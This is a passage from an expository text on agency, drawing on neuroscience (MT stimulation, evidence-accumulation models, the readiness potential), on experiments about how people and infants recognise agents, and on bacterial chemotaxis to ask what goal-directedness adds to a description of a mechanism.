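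Damage to MT provides evidence that the brain uses it to judge motion. The day after a toxin destroyed a few square millimetres of the area, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. It had trouble only on the side of its visual field that the damaged area serves, and it could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. It recovered within a week, so other parts of the brain can partly take over. But another monkey, which lost the whole of MT on one side, never fully recovered.

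The most direct evidence comes from stimulation. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction of motion, so a weak current through an electrode mostly excites neurons with the same preference. Newsome and colleagues applied such a current in a random half of the trials. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys, and the current had a statistically significant effect on the monkeys' reports at 30. At 29 of those 30, the monkey reported the neurons' preferred direction more often. At one site, the current had as much effect as making another 20.1% of the dots move in the preferred direction. Two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them shifted the monkey's reports in opposite directions.

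The current probably didn't just push the monkey's eyes to one side, because the positions of the lights varied from site to site and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The current also had little or no effect when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to. But the monkeys couldn't describe what they saw, so we don't know whether the dots looked different to them or they were just more inclined to choose one answer.

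Experimenters can also cause mistakes at will. When the dots drift left and the current makes a monkey report that they moved right, neurons that normally respond to rightward motion have fired even though the dots did not move that way. Teleosemanticists can say that these neurons have the function of indicating rightward motion and have misrepresented the dots.

### How evidence becomes a choice

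A neuron in MT responds to the dots from moment to moment, but the monkey has to settle on one answer. The standard explanation is an accumulator model, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until there is enough for one side. Let x be the evidence so far, with positive values favouring right and negative values favouring left. It starts at zero and changes by

dx = v dt + σ dW

where v is the average strength of the evidence, σ is the size of the noise and dW is a random step that is as likely to be up as down. The monkey chooses right if x reaches +a and left if it reaches −a. If the dots are moving right, its chance of being correct is

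1 / (1 + exp(−2va/σ²))

and the average time it takes is

(a/v) tanh(va/σ²)

If v = 0.5, a = 1 and σ = 1, the monkey is right about 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. The table shows what happens if the evidence or the threshold changes while σ stays at 1.

| Evidence (v) | Threshold (a) | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
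| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

Doubling the threshold makes the monkey more accurate but much slower, while doubling the strength of the evidence makes it more accurate and faster. The model therefore explains why people and animals make more mistakes when they hurry, and why difficult judgements take longer.

The model also predicts how stimulation should affect decision time. Suppose the current adds 0.25 to the evidence for right. If the dots are moving right, the average time falls from 0.92 to 0.85. If they are moving left, the current opposes the evidence from the dots, and the average time rises to 0.98. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready, and found that stimulating neurons in MT sped up decisions for the neurons' preferred direction and slowed those for the opposite one.

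The accumulated evidence itself seems to show up in LIP, a brain area further from the signals coming from the eyes and closer to the control of eye movements. When researchers average the firing of LIP neurons over many trials, it climbs steadily, and climbs faster if more dots move together. But the average would also climb smoothly if the firing in each trial jumped suddenly at a different moment. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once, which allowed them to follow single decisions using a weighted sum of the neurons' firing. In each trial this sum wandered up and down as it climbed, and its values in different trials spread apart over time much as the model predicts. It also predicted the monkey's choice about as well as the model's x would have.

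Many patterns of firing give the same weighted sum, so the decision signal resembles the monkeys' intentions to reach in Andersen's experiment, where the average firing rate mattered more than exactly which neurons fired.

It is less clear that the decision depends on LIP. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites experiments in which silencing LIP neurons had no effect on judgements about moving dots. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that silencing them does impair decisions, but that the brain compensates, which could explain why other researchers saw no effect. The threshold may also be outside LIP. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers inactivated the superior colliculus, a deeper structure that helps control eye movements. Activity in LIP then built up for longer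 and reached a higher level before the monkey answered, as if whatever normally stops the process had become harder to trigger. LIP activity can therefore track a decision closely even if other areas also help to make it.

The model also leaves much of agency unexplained. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* points out that evidence accumulation describes at best how an agent selects among given options, not where the options come from. The experimenters gave the monkeys two lights and a reason to choose between them. The model also doesn't explain what makes x evidence about the dots, which would require a theory of content.

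### The readiness potential

A monkey in the dot task responds to something on a screen. People also move without an external signal, and research on these movements has influenced debates about free will more than the dot task has. A second or more before such a movement, the voltage over the middle of the scalp slowly starts to become more negative, a change called the readiness potential.

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues compared the time at which people felt they had decided to move with the onset of the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity that precedes voluntary movement. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe the usual design. A person watches a dot going round a clock face, presses a key whenever she wants, and then reports where the dot was when she decided to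 press. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that in Libet's experiment the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. Many people concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the conscious intention comes too late to matter. Libet thought that a person could still consciously veto the movement.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the timing alone. An intention with earlier causes in the brain can still cause what happens next, just as a nerve signal has earlier causes and still makes a muscle contract. *The performance of mind* adds that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move at some point, because they had agreed to do the experiment. At most, their awareness of exactly when they would move came late.

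A more radical objection, proposed by Aaron Schurger and colleagues in 2012, is that the readiness potential may be a by-product of averaging and not the start of anything. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, explain that researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average backwards, without checking whether a movement follows every similar rise in voltage. Suppose we took the first day above 35 °C in each of fifty summers and averaged the temperatures over the week before it. The average would probably climb towards that day, because warm days often come in runs, but this wouldn't mean that something had decided a week earlier to make that day hot.

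Schurger's model is an accumulator that leaks:

dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, use I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would level off where the input balances the leak, at

I/k = 0.22

and the person would never move. A movement happens when random fluctuations carry x over the threshold. Any single run rises and falls many times, but the average of all runs, lined up by the moment of crossing, rises smoothly like the readiness potential. On this reading, the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, which comes just before the movement, and the earlier rise is mostly noise that happened to end in one.

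This removes the evidence for an early unconscious decision, but it doesn't show that the conscious decision does anything. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what causal role a decision to move now could have if the threshold is crossed at a random time. One answer is that it has little role in this task, because participants have no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

If noise causes the readiness potential, the potential should be weaker when people have reasons for their choice. Maoz and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who saw the names of two charities in each trial and pressed a left or right key. In some trials they chose which charity they would like to receive $1,000. In others both charities received $500 whichever key they pressed. People took about 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1 second over the others. Their choices agreed with their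 earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time, close to chance, when it didn't.

On average, the readiness potential was clear before arbitrary choices but weak or absent before important ones. In the second before the key press, the voltage sloped significantly downwards in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices and in 5 of the 18 for important ones, so some people may have had a readiness potential before important choices too. The statistical evidence that it was completely absent also depended partly on which stretch of the recording served as the baseline. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the readiness potential as a general sign that the brain has already decided.

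Other results suggest the opposite. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the readiness potential was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. In their own experiment, 49 adults saw either a balloon with two colours and chose one, or a balloon with a single colour, which they had to accept. They always pressed the same key as soon as they had decided and indicated the colour afterwards, so the first movement did not depend on the choice. Two signals, one over the back of the head and the other a rhythm related to preparing a movement, changed faster before quick responses and reached about the same level just before every response, as an accumulator should.

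The readiness potential over the side of the brain that controls the right hand also reached a common level, but the evidence that it rose faster before quick responses was less reliable. Fong and colleagues think this signal resembles a late gate for moving the hand, not the decision. Free choices may therefore involve the same kind of accumulation as judgements about dots. But none of the signals differed reliably between free and forced trials, so they may reflect preparing to answer more than weighing preferences. The free choices were also between balloon colours, which matter much less to most people than who gets $1,000.

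### When people notice an intention

Libet's argument depends on people being able to report when they formed an intention. Gavenas and colleagues studied intentions without Libet's clock. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they felt like it. In some trials a tone sounded before they pressed the key, and they had to stop themselves from moving and report whether they had been preparing to.

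Earlier studies of this kind had found a readiness potential before the tone only when people reported that they were preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that this came from trials in which people were too close to moving to stop. They excluded trials in which people pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone. In the remaining trials, the voltage before the tone was about the same whether or not people said they had been preparing. When they added the excluded trials back to those in which people said they had been preparing, a signal like the readiness potential reappeared.

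This is difficult to reconcile with the view that the readiness potential begins when someone unconsciously decides to move, because simulations based on that view predict a stronger signal before "yes" answers. The only simulation the researchers tried that fitted the results combined Schurger's noisy accumulator with reports that depended on whether x was rising just after the tone. If that model is right, the question itself prompted people to check what their brains were doing, and they answered based on what they found then. But there may be other explanations, since the researchers tested only a few.

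Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied intentions in a man with paralysed limbs who had electrodes in his motor cortex. When a computer detected from his neurons that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The researchers could therefore block a movement he intended, or close his hand when he had not intended anything. On average, his neurons began firing more within 14 milliseconds of the time at which he reported the intention, with an uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds.

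That looks like a much closer match than in Libet's experiment, but it is hard to interpret because the man also reported that his hand had moved almost half a second before it did. Another result may be more important. When the computer detected an intention but the hand stayed still, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when the hand moved. So the reported time of an intention seems to depend partly on what happens after it. The experiment involved only one person, but if other people's reports shift in the same way, a gap of 350 milliseconds between the readiness potential and a reported intention is not very informative.

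### Intentions and movements from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of patients who are awake during an operation, and can ask them what it feels like. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues describe doing this with seven patients in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009). When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, though recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

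Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that patients described the effect of parietal stimulation, in their own words, as wanting or desiring to move. After a weak current, one said that he "felt a desire to lick my lips". After a stronger one, he thought he had spoken, and asked what he had said. Yong contrasts this with Itzhak Fried's 1991 experiments, in which stimulating a different region, the supplementary motor area, gave people an urge to move that seemed to come from outside their own will.

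People can also fail to notice that a movement they intended has stopped. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients made a hand movement while reporting how it was going. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand without the patients noticing, whereas they did notice when stimulating an area that processes touch stopped it.

The patient whose arm moves without his knowledge was not guiding it and has not raised it, just as someone whose arm is lifted by a nurse has not raised it. The patient who feels the desire to move has something like an intention but does not move. So although an intention, a movement and the belief that one has moved normally occur together, they depend on at least partly different activity in the brain. This fits causal theories of action, but it doesn't show what the right connection between an intention and a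 movement is, because the induced desire did not produce the movement in any of these cases.

### Whether the results count against dualism

Studies like Desmurget's refute the view that intentions always begin in the soul and only then affect the brain. Yong writes that they challenge Descartes's view, because they show that the intention to move comes from electrical activity in neurons. But Descartes thought that soul and body act on each other. Interactionist dualists like him expect judgements and intentions to change when the brain changes, just as physicalists do. They can say that the electrode excited the parietal cortex, which then caused the soul to want to move. In the same way, stimulating MT could give a monkey's soul, if it had one, misleading information about the dots.

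The timing of the readiness potential doesn't settle whether dualism is true either. If the potential were an unconscious decision, its timing would count against a soul that starts every voluntary movement by a conscious choice. On Schurger's reading, the potential is not evidence of such a decision, so this argument against the soul fails. A property dualist about experience can accept all of these results.

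These experiments didn't test causal closure directly enough to provide evidence against interaction. The noise in an accumulator model stands for everything the experimenters didn't measure, and a good fit to the data doesn't show that all of it had physical causes.

However, a soul is unlikely to act through the noise, because if it pushed x towards the right answer for a reason, the push would be part of v, the steady pull of the evidence, rather than the noise. In the dot task, v depends on how many dots move together, and experimenters can change the monkey's answers by exciting neurons that respond to that motion. The experiments give no reason to think that the judgement needs a soul, although a dualist can still add one to this account.

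## Experiments on how people recognise agents

People usually decide whether something is an agent by watching it, without knowing anything about its brain. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, investigated how much movement alone contributes to this judgement. They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. To make the film, they moved cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

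Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a film of moving geometric shapes and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described living things, usually people, and 19 students told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and escapes when the weaker man opens the door. All 33 wrote as if the shapes moved the door, never the reverse.

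Another 36 students were asked to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection. Heider and Simmel traced such judgements to particular movements. For example, the small triangle and the disc seem to be allies because they arrive, move about and leave together. When 44 more students saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. These students also had to say what kind of person each shape was, so only the first group's answers show that viewers see agents without prompting.

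Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "chases" and "fight" to list the events in the film, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. This fits Dennett's view that a description in terms of goals can be shorter. But the cardboard shapes had no goals. Viewers were right that there were goals behind the movements, but they attributed them to the shapes instead of to the people who had arranged the movements.

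According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers were still using the same black-and-white film 75 years later. Other displays produce similar impressions. Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, describes an experiment by Tao Gao and colleagues in which people moved a cursor around a screen full of randomly drifting chevrons. The chevrons seemed to chase the cursor when they pointed at it, but not when they pointed 90° away from it. In one version, people also had to avoid a red shape that really was chasing them. They did worst when the chevrons pointed at their cursor, although they would have done better to ignore the chevrons' direction.

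Westfall concludes that people see agents and don't just infer that they are there. He also cites an experiment in which people shown two photographs side by side could look towards the one with an animal in it within about 120 milliseconds. In a different experiment, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds to look at a diamond of a known colour. The comparison is rough, and recognising an animal in a photograph is not the same as recognising a goal. Westfall accepts that each result has other possible explanations, but thinks they are less plausible when the results are taken together. Even if he is right, seeing something as an agent is weak evidence that it is one, because the chevrons look like hunters even though they move at random.

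### What infants expect

Infants can't describe what they see, but they tend to look longer at events that are new or unexpected. Researchers therefore show them the same event until they lose interest, and then change something. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with an animated circle in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), and the psychologist Amanda Woodward used it with a human hand in 1998.

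| Familiar event | Test: new movement, same goal | Test: old movement | Infants looked longer at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small circle jumps over a block to reach a large circle | With the block gone, it goes straight to the large circle | With the block gone, it still jumps | The needless jump |
| A hand reaches to the left for toy A | After the toys swap places, it reaches right for toy A | It reaches left, for toy B | The reach for toy B |

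The infants looked longer at the old movements than at the new ones, which suggests that they had taken the small circle to be trying to reach the large one, and the hand to be trying to get toy A. If they had noticed only how things moved, they should have looked longer at the new movements.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain the first result by a principle of rational action. A goal explains a movement only if the movement is the most reasonable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. With the block in place, jumping is the shortest way to the large circle. Once the block is gone, a straight path is shorter, so the goal no longer explains the jump.

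Csibra and Gergely argue that infants can apply this principle without crediting the circle with a mind. Saying that a chicken crosses the road "to get to the other side" explains the action without mentioning a desire. This kind of explanation fails when someone acts on a false belief, as when a man searches the fridge for milk that isn't there. They suggest that children later add beliefs and desires to explain such cases, but admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants already attribute mental states to the circle. They propose testing children with autism, who often have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs. If understanding goals is a separate ability, these children should react to the needless jump as other children do.

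It is less clear whether infants must recognise something as an agent before they attribute a goal to it. In Woodward's experiments, infants responded differently when an inanimate object replaced the hand. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found that five-month-olds did attribute a goal to a cardboard box that seemed to move by itself. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, notes that several theorists think infants rely on motion cues. But he and Gergely also report similar results from a version of the circle experiment with no cues that the circle was alive or moving itself. Perhaps infants can attribute goals in more than one way, and seeing something take a sensible path around an obstacle is enough by itself.

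That cue is close to the test of whether a system would change its behaviour to reach the same result. A target-seeking torpedo passes this test, so infants seem to use a fairly good sign of goals. The animated circle fails it, because it would have followed the path the animators gave it wherever the block was. An observer who sees only a few movements can't tell the two kinds of system apart.

### Agents as causes

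Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips, in *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects*, tested whether people treat agents as a special kind of cause, and found that seeming animate made no difference to how people judged what a ball had caused. In some of their animated videos, a billiard ball curved towards another ball as if steering itself, and in others it rolled as an ordinary ball would. Both versions hit the second ball at the same place, angle and speed. The 105 participants rated how animate the first ball seemed, giving it an average of 87 out of 100 when it appeared to steer itself and 34 when it rolled normally. In both cases, they agreed equally strongly that it had caused the other ball to land in a pocket or miss it. They agreed most when it had knocked the other ball into a pocket that it would otherwise have missed.

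The second experiment involved overdetermination. A ball is already rolling towards a tower of blocks when another ball hits it, and the tower falls, as it would have done anyway. Some participants had first seen the second ball chase the other around as if playing with it, while the rest had seen two ordinary balls bouncing about. Both groups then watched the same collision. People who thought the second ball was alive rated it as more of a cause. They also agreed more that the tower would have stayed up without it, with an average rating of 51 out of 100, compared with 30 among the others. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that these participants were imagining what the ball could have done differently, such as stopping the other ball, though participants weren't asked about this directly.

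In a third experiment, people learned that the pink ball's job was to protect the green ball's tower, and then saw the pink ball knock the green ball into the tower. They rated the pink ball as more of a cause than people rated an ordinary ball in the same collision. But when the green ball wanted to protect its own tower and hit a ball that then knocked the tower down, people rated the green ball about the same as an ordinary ball. They may have thought this was an accident.

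Most of these judgements fit List and Menzies's view that a cause makes a difference to its effect, but one result is closer to Kim's idea that a cause produces its effect. When both balls in the second experiment seemed lifeless, people gave the highest rating to the ball that touched the tower, although they mostly denied that the tower would have stayed up without it. The ordinary notion of a cause may therefore contain both ideas, which would help explain why the exclusion argument seems convincing to some people and confused to others.

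In *Exceptionalist Naturalism*, Turri tested the claim, made by some psychologists and philosophers, that people ordinarily think of agents as entirely outside the causal order. In the first of his seven experiments, 160 people read about a person or a computer that was about to place a bet or make a donation. In the story, everything in the causal history of the physical world was leading inevitably to one choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median agreement that a different choice was still possible was 5 for the person and 2 for the computer. A second experiment, in which "the physics of information processing" guaranteed the bet, gave the same medians. In a third, people thought that a person or a raccoon on a ledge could still avoid a causally determined fall, but that a tennis ball couldn't.

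The fourth experiment used nine kinds of thing. Each was next to two lights, and the laws of physics guaranteed that it would turn towards the left light.

| What was between the lights | Average agreement that it could still turn right (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 |
| Dolphin | 4.72 |
| Crow | 4.43 |
| Cat | 4.27 |
| Frog | 4.20 |
| Grasshopper | 3.89 |
| Solar panel | 3.13 |
| Plant | 3.10 |
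| Robot | 2.76 |

Turri's other experiments show that people think human actions have causes. Participants strongly agreed that a man's beliefs, wants and brain activity had caused his bet. In the sixth experiment, the same participants also thought he could have bet differently. In the seventh, participants read that a man or a computer had learned from the news that a horse was injured, and had then bet that it would lose. Asked whether the news "caused" or "explains" the bet, 78% chose "caused" for the man and 68% for the computer. Turri concludes that people see agents as part of the causal order but with an unusual power to resist it.

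The second half of this conclusion is less secure. In the first experiment, people gave the supposedly inevitable choice an average probability of only 86%, so many seem not to have accepted the story. Among those who put it at 100%, median agreement that the person could choose differently was 2, higher than the 1 for the computer, but most of them disagreed that the person had another option. In the second experiment, the corresponding median for the person was 4, which is neutral. People may also have taken "could" to mean that the person would have done something else if he had wanted to, which is compatible with determinism.

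### How people sort minds

The word "agency" may not match any single idea that people have. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* describes a survey, published in 2007, in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to judge the mental capacities of 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God. The researchers found two dimensions in these judgements. Agency covered capacities such as self-control, morality and planning, and experience covered feelings such as hunger, fear and pain. People rated the baby high in experience but low in agency, God high in agency but low in experience, and ordinary adults high in both.

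Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, asked people about 40 capacities and found three dimensions, none of which was agency. Each dimension was a group of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. The first consisted mainly of bodily experiences, such as hunger and pain, the second of social emotions, such as guilt and pride, and the third of perceiving and thinking, such as seeing and remembering. In the first study, about 400 people rated either a beetle or a robot. In the second, another 400 rated both, and in the third, 431 people each rated one of 21 things ranging from a stapler to an adult human. All three studies produced similar groups.

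Weisman and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for reducing its data to one score per character for each of 18 capacities. With only 13 characters, such an analysis is unlikely to find more than one or two dimensions, and experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation. This is a good reason to doubt that there are exactly two dimensions. But the number found also depends on which capacities and characters researchers ask about, so there may not be exactly three either.

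How the capacities usually associated with agency were grouped may matter more than the number of groups. In the study of beetles and robots, ratings for working towards a goal and making choices correlated with those for seeing and remembering, while free will was grouped with hunger and pain, and telling right from wrong with guilt. So someone who credited a robot with a better memory would tend to credit it with goals too, but not especially with free will. Philosophers' definitions of agency differ in a similar way, since some require only goal-directed change and others require control over one's choices. Both surveys predate today's chatbots, and people may now judge machines differently.

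### The effect of describing a mechanism

Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, argues that people are less ready to see a system as an agent once they understand it as a mechanism whose behaviour can be explained by what its parts do. For example, shapes that move in a straight line at a constant speed don't usually seem to have minds, perhaps because a single push would explain their movement. She also cites a 2007 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, who described people's decisions in terms of either neuroscience or thoughts, desires and plans. Readers of the neuroscientific descriptions were less likely to say that the people described had free will or were morally responsible.

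Adleberg's other evidence comes from brain scans. Anthony Jack and colleagues gave people stories and videos about either other people's thoughts or physical problems, such as whether a flare fired straight up from a moving snowmobile would land in front of it after the driver braked. Some brain regions were more active than at rest during the social tasks and less active than at rest during the physical ones, and other regions did the reverse. This may be why it is hard to think of something as a mechanism and as an agent at the same moment. But people can switch between the two descriptions, so the result doesn't show that they are incompatible.

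She then argues that people must understand a system as an agent to have the intuition that it is conscious. She relies on work by Adam Arico and colleagues, who gave people two seconds to accept or reject statements, for example that an insect feels pain. People attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70% of trials, but to plants in only 10% and to vehicles in 6%. If Adleberg is right about both steps, describing a system's parts makes it seem unconscious even if it is conscious.

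*Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports experiments in which participants read about a humanoid machine that behaved almost exactly like a person. Some read that its internal mechanisms were deterministic, so that the same inputs would always lead to the same behaviour, and others that they were indeterministic. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the machine was conscious was 2.5 in the first group and 4.2 in the second. The difference remained when the question no longer mentioned making decisions. In a third study, people who read the deterministic description were also less willing to say the machine had free will, deliberated or held beliefs, and the results suggested that their judgements about its agency partly explained the effect on whether they thought it conscious.

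Saying that scientists could predict and control the machine made no statistically significant difference to judgements of consciousness. Both versions of the determinism story also mentioned mechanisms, so determinism made the difference rather than the mere presence of a mechanism. A deterministic system can compare several actions and pick one, but people may assume that if a system's parts leave only one possible outcome, the system has no options and so isn't really deciding. This mistaken inference may partly explain why people feel that mechanism and agency are opposed.

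Adleberg concludes that we shouldn't rely on intuitions about several famous thought experiments. In Searle's Chinese Room, readers learn about a man following rules before they consider whether the whole room understands Chinese. Swampman's friends would think he was conscious as soon as they met him, but Davidson's readers first meet him as a collection of particles. Block imagines the people of China together carrying out the functions of a single brain. Leibniz imagined enlarging a human body until a visitor could walk inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception.

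Adleberg has a good objection to any argument that relies only on the feeling that such a system couldn't think. But her own argument assumes that a mechanistic description is irrelevant to whether a system has a mind, and sometimes it is relevant. Learning how Heider and Simmel moved their cardboard triangles gives us a good reason to deny that the triangles chased anyone. Block's objection to his table machine is likewise about how it produces its replies. Leibniz's mill gives no such reason. A visitor inside a target-seeking torpedo would also find only parts affecting one another. No single part would explain why the torpedo turned towards the ship, but the way the parts worked together would.

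## Observed cases from bacteria to machines that run experiments

Biologists understand unusually well how the parts of a swimming bacterium work together to bring it to food. This makes it a good case for asking what we add to a description of its mechanism when we say that the bacterium has a goal.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli* lives in the gut and is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. As *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* explains, when the filaments turn anticlockwise they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When they turn clockwise they fly apart, and the cell tumbles and points in a new direction. A typical run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*.

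The cell can't steer, because the direction it faces after a tumble is largely random. Like most bacteria, it is also too small to compare the amounts of sugar at its two ends, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* points out. Instead it compares the amount now with the amount a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if there is more now:

1. Sugar, or a protein carrying it, binds to receptors on the cell's surface.
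2. The receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA attaches fewer phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY.
4. CheY with a phosphate group makes the flagella turn clockwise, so when there is less of it the cell keeps running.

Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds when it is heading towards the sugar and 0.9 seconds when it is heading away. One run in each direction takes it 24 micrometres forward and 18 back. Including 0.2 seconds for two tumbles, the cell gains 6 micrometres in 2.3 seconds, which is somewhat more than its own length every second.

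The comparison with the past depends on a second, slower process. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. The tags make CheA more active, and CheA in turn stimulates the enzyme that removes them. In simplified form,

change in m per second = r(a₀ − a)

where m is the number of tags, a is CheA's activity, a₀ is its usual activity and r is the speed of the process. When sugar arrives, a falls below a₀, so m rises until a is back at a₀. Engineers call this integral feedback. If the sugar then stays constant, the cell tumbles at its usual rate again, however much sugar there is. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes the tags as a molecular memory, because their number lags behind the sugar and so reflects how much there was before.

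In the model used in *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*, the memory lasts about four times as long as a run. A rough version of such a model is

tumbling rate = usual rate × [1 − k(recent − earlier)]

where "recent" is the average amount of sugar over the last two seconds, "earlier" is the average over the two seconds before that, and k is the cell's sensitivity. A steady 100 units and a steady 500 units both give the usual rate. If the amount is rising by one unit a second, the recent average is two units higher than the earlier one, and with k = 0.1 the cell tumbles 20% less often.

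Unlike a thermostat, which has a setting for the temperature it brings about, the bacterium has no part that specifies where it should end up. Its feedback holds CheA's activity steady, not the amount of sugar.

### What "it seeks sugar" adds

Someone who had never heard of CheA could say that the bacterium seeks sugar and correctly predict that cells will gather around a drop of it. This description is short and usually right, but in some situations it gives wrong predictions where an account of the mechanism gives correct ones.

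| Situation | Prediction from "it seeks sugar" | Prediction from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A source of sugar appears nearby | Cells gather around it | Cells gather around it |
| Someone stirs in sugar evenly | No change, since nowhere is better than anywhere else | Cells tumble less for a while, then return to their usual rate |
| Cells meet a chemical that fits their receptors but that they can't digest | They ignore it | They gather around it |

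In the second and third situations, bacteria do what the mechanism predicts. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that some chemicals attract *E. coli* even though it can hardly digest them, while some that it digests well do not. We could say instead that the bacterium seeks whatever its receptors detect, but then we need to know about the receptors, and the description loses most of its brevity.

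Describing bacteria by their goals does help when we compare species. In the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, part of the chemistry is the reverse of that in *E. coli*. Attractants make CheA more active, and CheY with a phosphate group keeps the cell running. A description of the *E. coli* pathway would be wrong for this species, but "it seeks sugar" is about as accurate for one as for the other. One of Fulda's conditions for a scientific concept of agency is that explanations can't do without it. The comparison shows that goals are useful for stating what the two species have in common, but not that they are indispensable, because a biologist could also say that both run for longer when an attractant is increasing.

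Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, describe a trade-off between step-by-step explanations and explanations that mention goals. A step-by-step explanation of the heart would fill a book, whereas "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough. Explanations that mention goals can also suggest hypotheses, but they may mislead. Biologists once thought worker bees' role was to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

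A goal also gives researchers a standard for assessing a mechanism. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much useful information a cell could get from the molecules reaching its receptors, then measured how much its signalling pathway encodes. The pathway encodes about a hundredth of that amount because the cell's own signalling is noisy. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) adds that in simulations an ideal cell would climb towards the attractant a few times faster. Real cells still reach the attractant, and *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) says this is because runs and tumbles average out much of the noise over time. To ask how good a cell is at chemotaxis, or which information is useful to it, we have to assume that climbing towards the attractant counts as success. The chemistry of CheA doesn't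 provide that standard, though natural selection might.

### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists go further and want to treat all organisms as agents. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that there is no evidence that this could advance experimental research. They argue against the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors left more descendants by doing so. The other requires mental representations of goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have.

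DiFrisco and Gawne's main argument is that an animal's behaviour is consistent with too many goals to show which one it has. Animals reliably tend towards death, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. We also can't tell what is good for an organism just by watching it. Males of *Antechinus*, a small marsupial, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, and to find out whether it is adaptive, we have to check whether such males have more offspring. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that goals unrelated to reproduction can be established only in creatures that can report what they are thinking.

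That conclusion seems too strict. A mouse can't report anything, but interventions like those on the icy floor could still show whether it was trying to get the cheese. These interventions don't identify one goal without further assumptions, but neither do people's reports, which can be mistaken.

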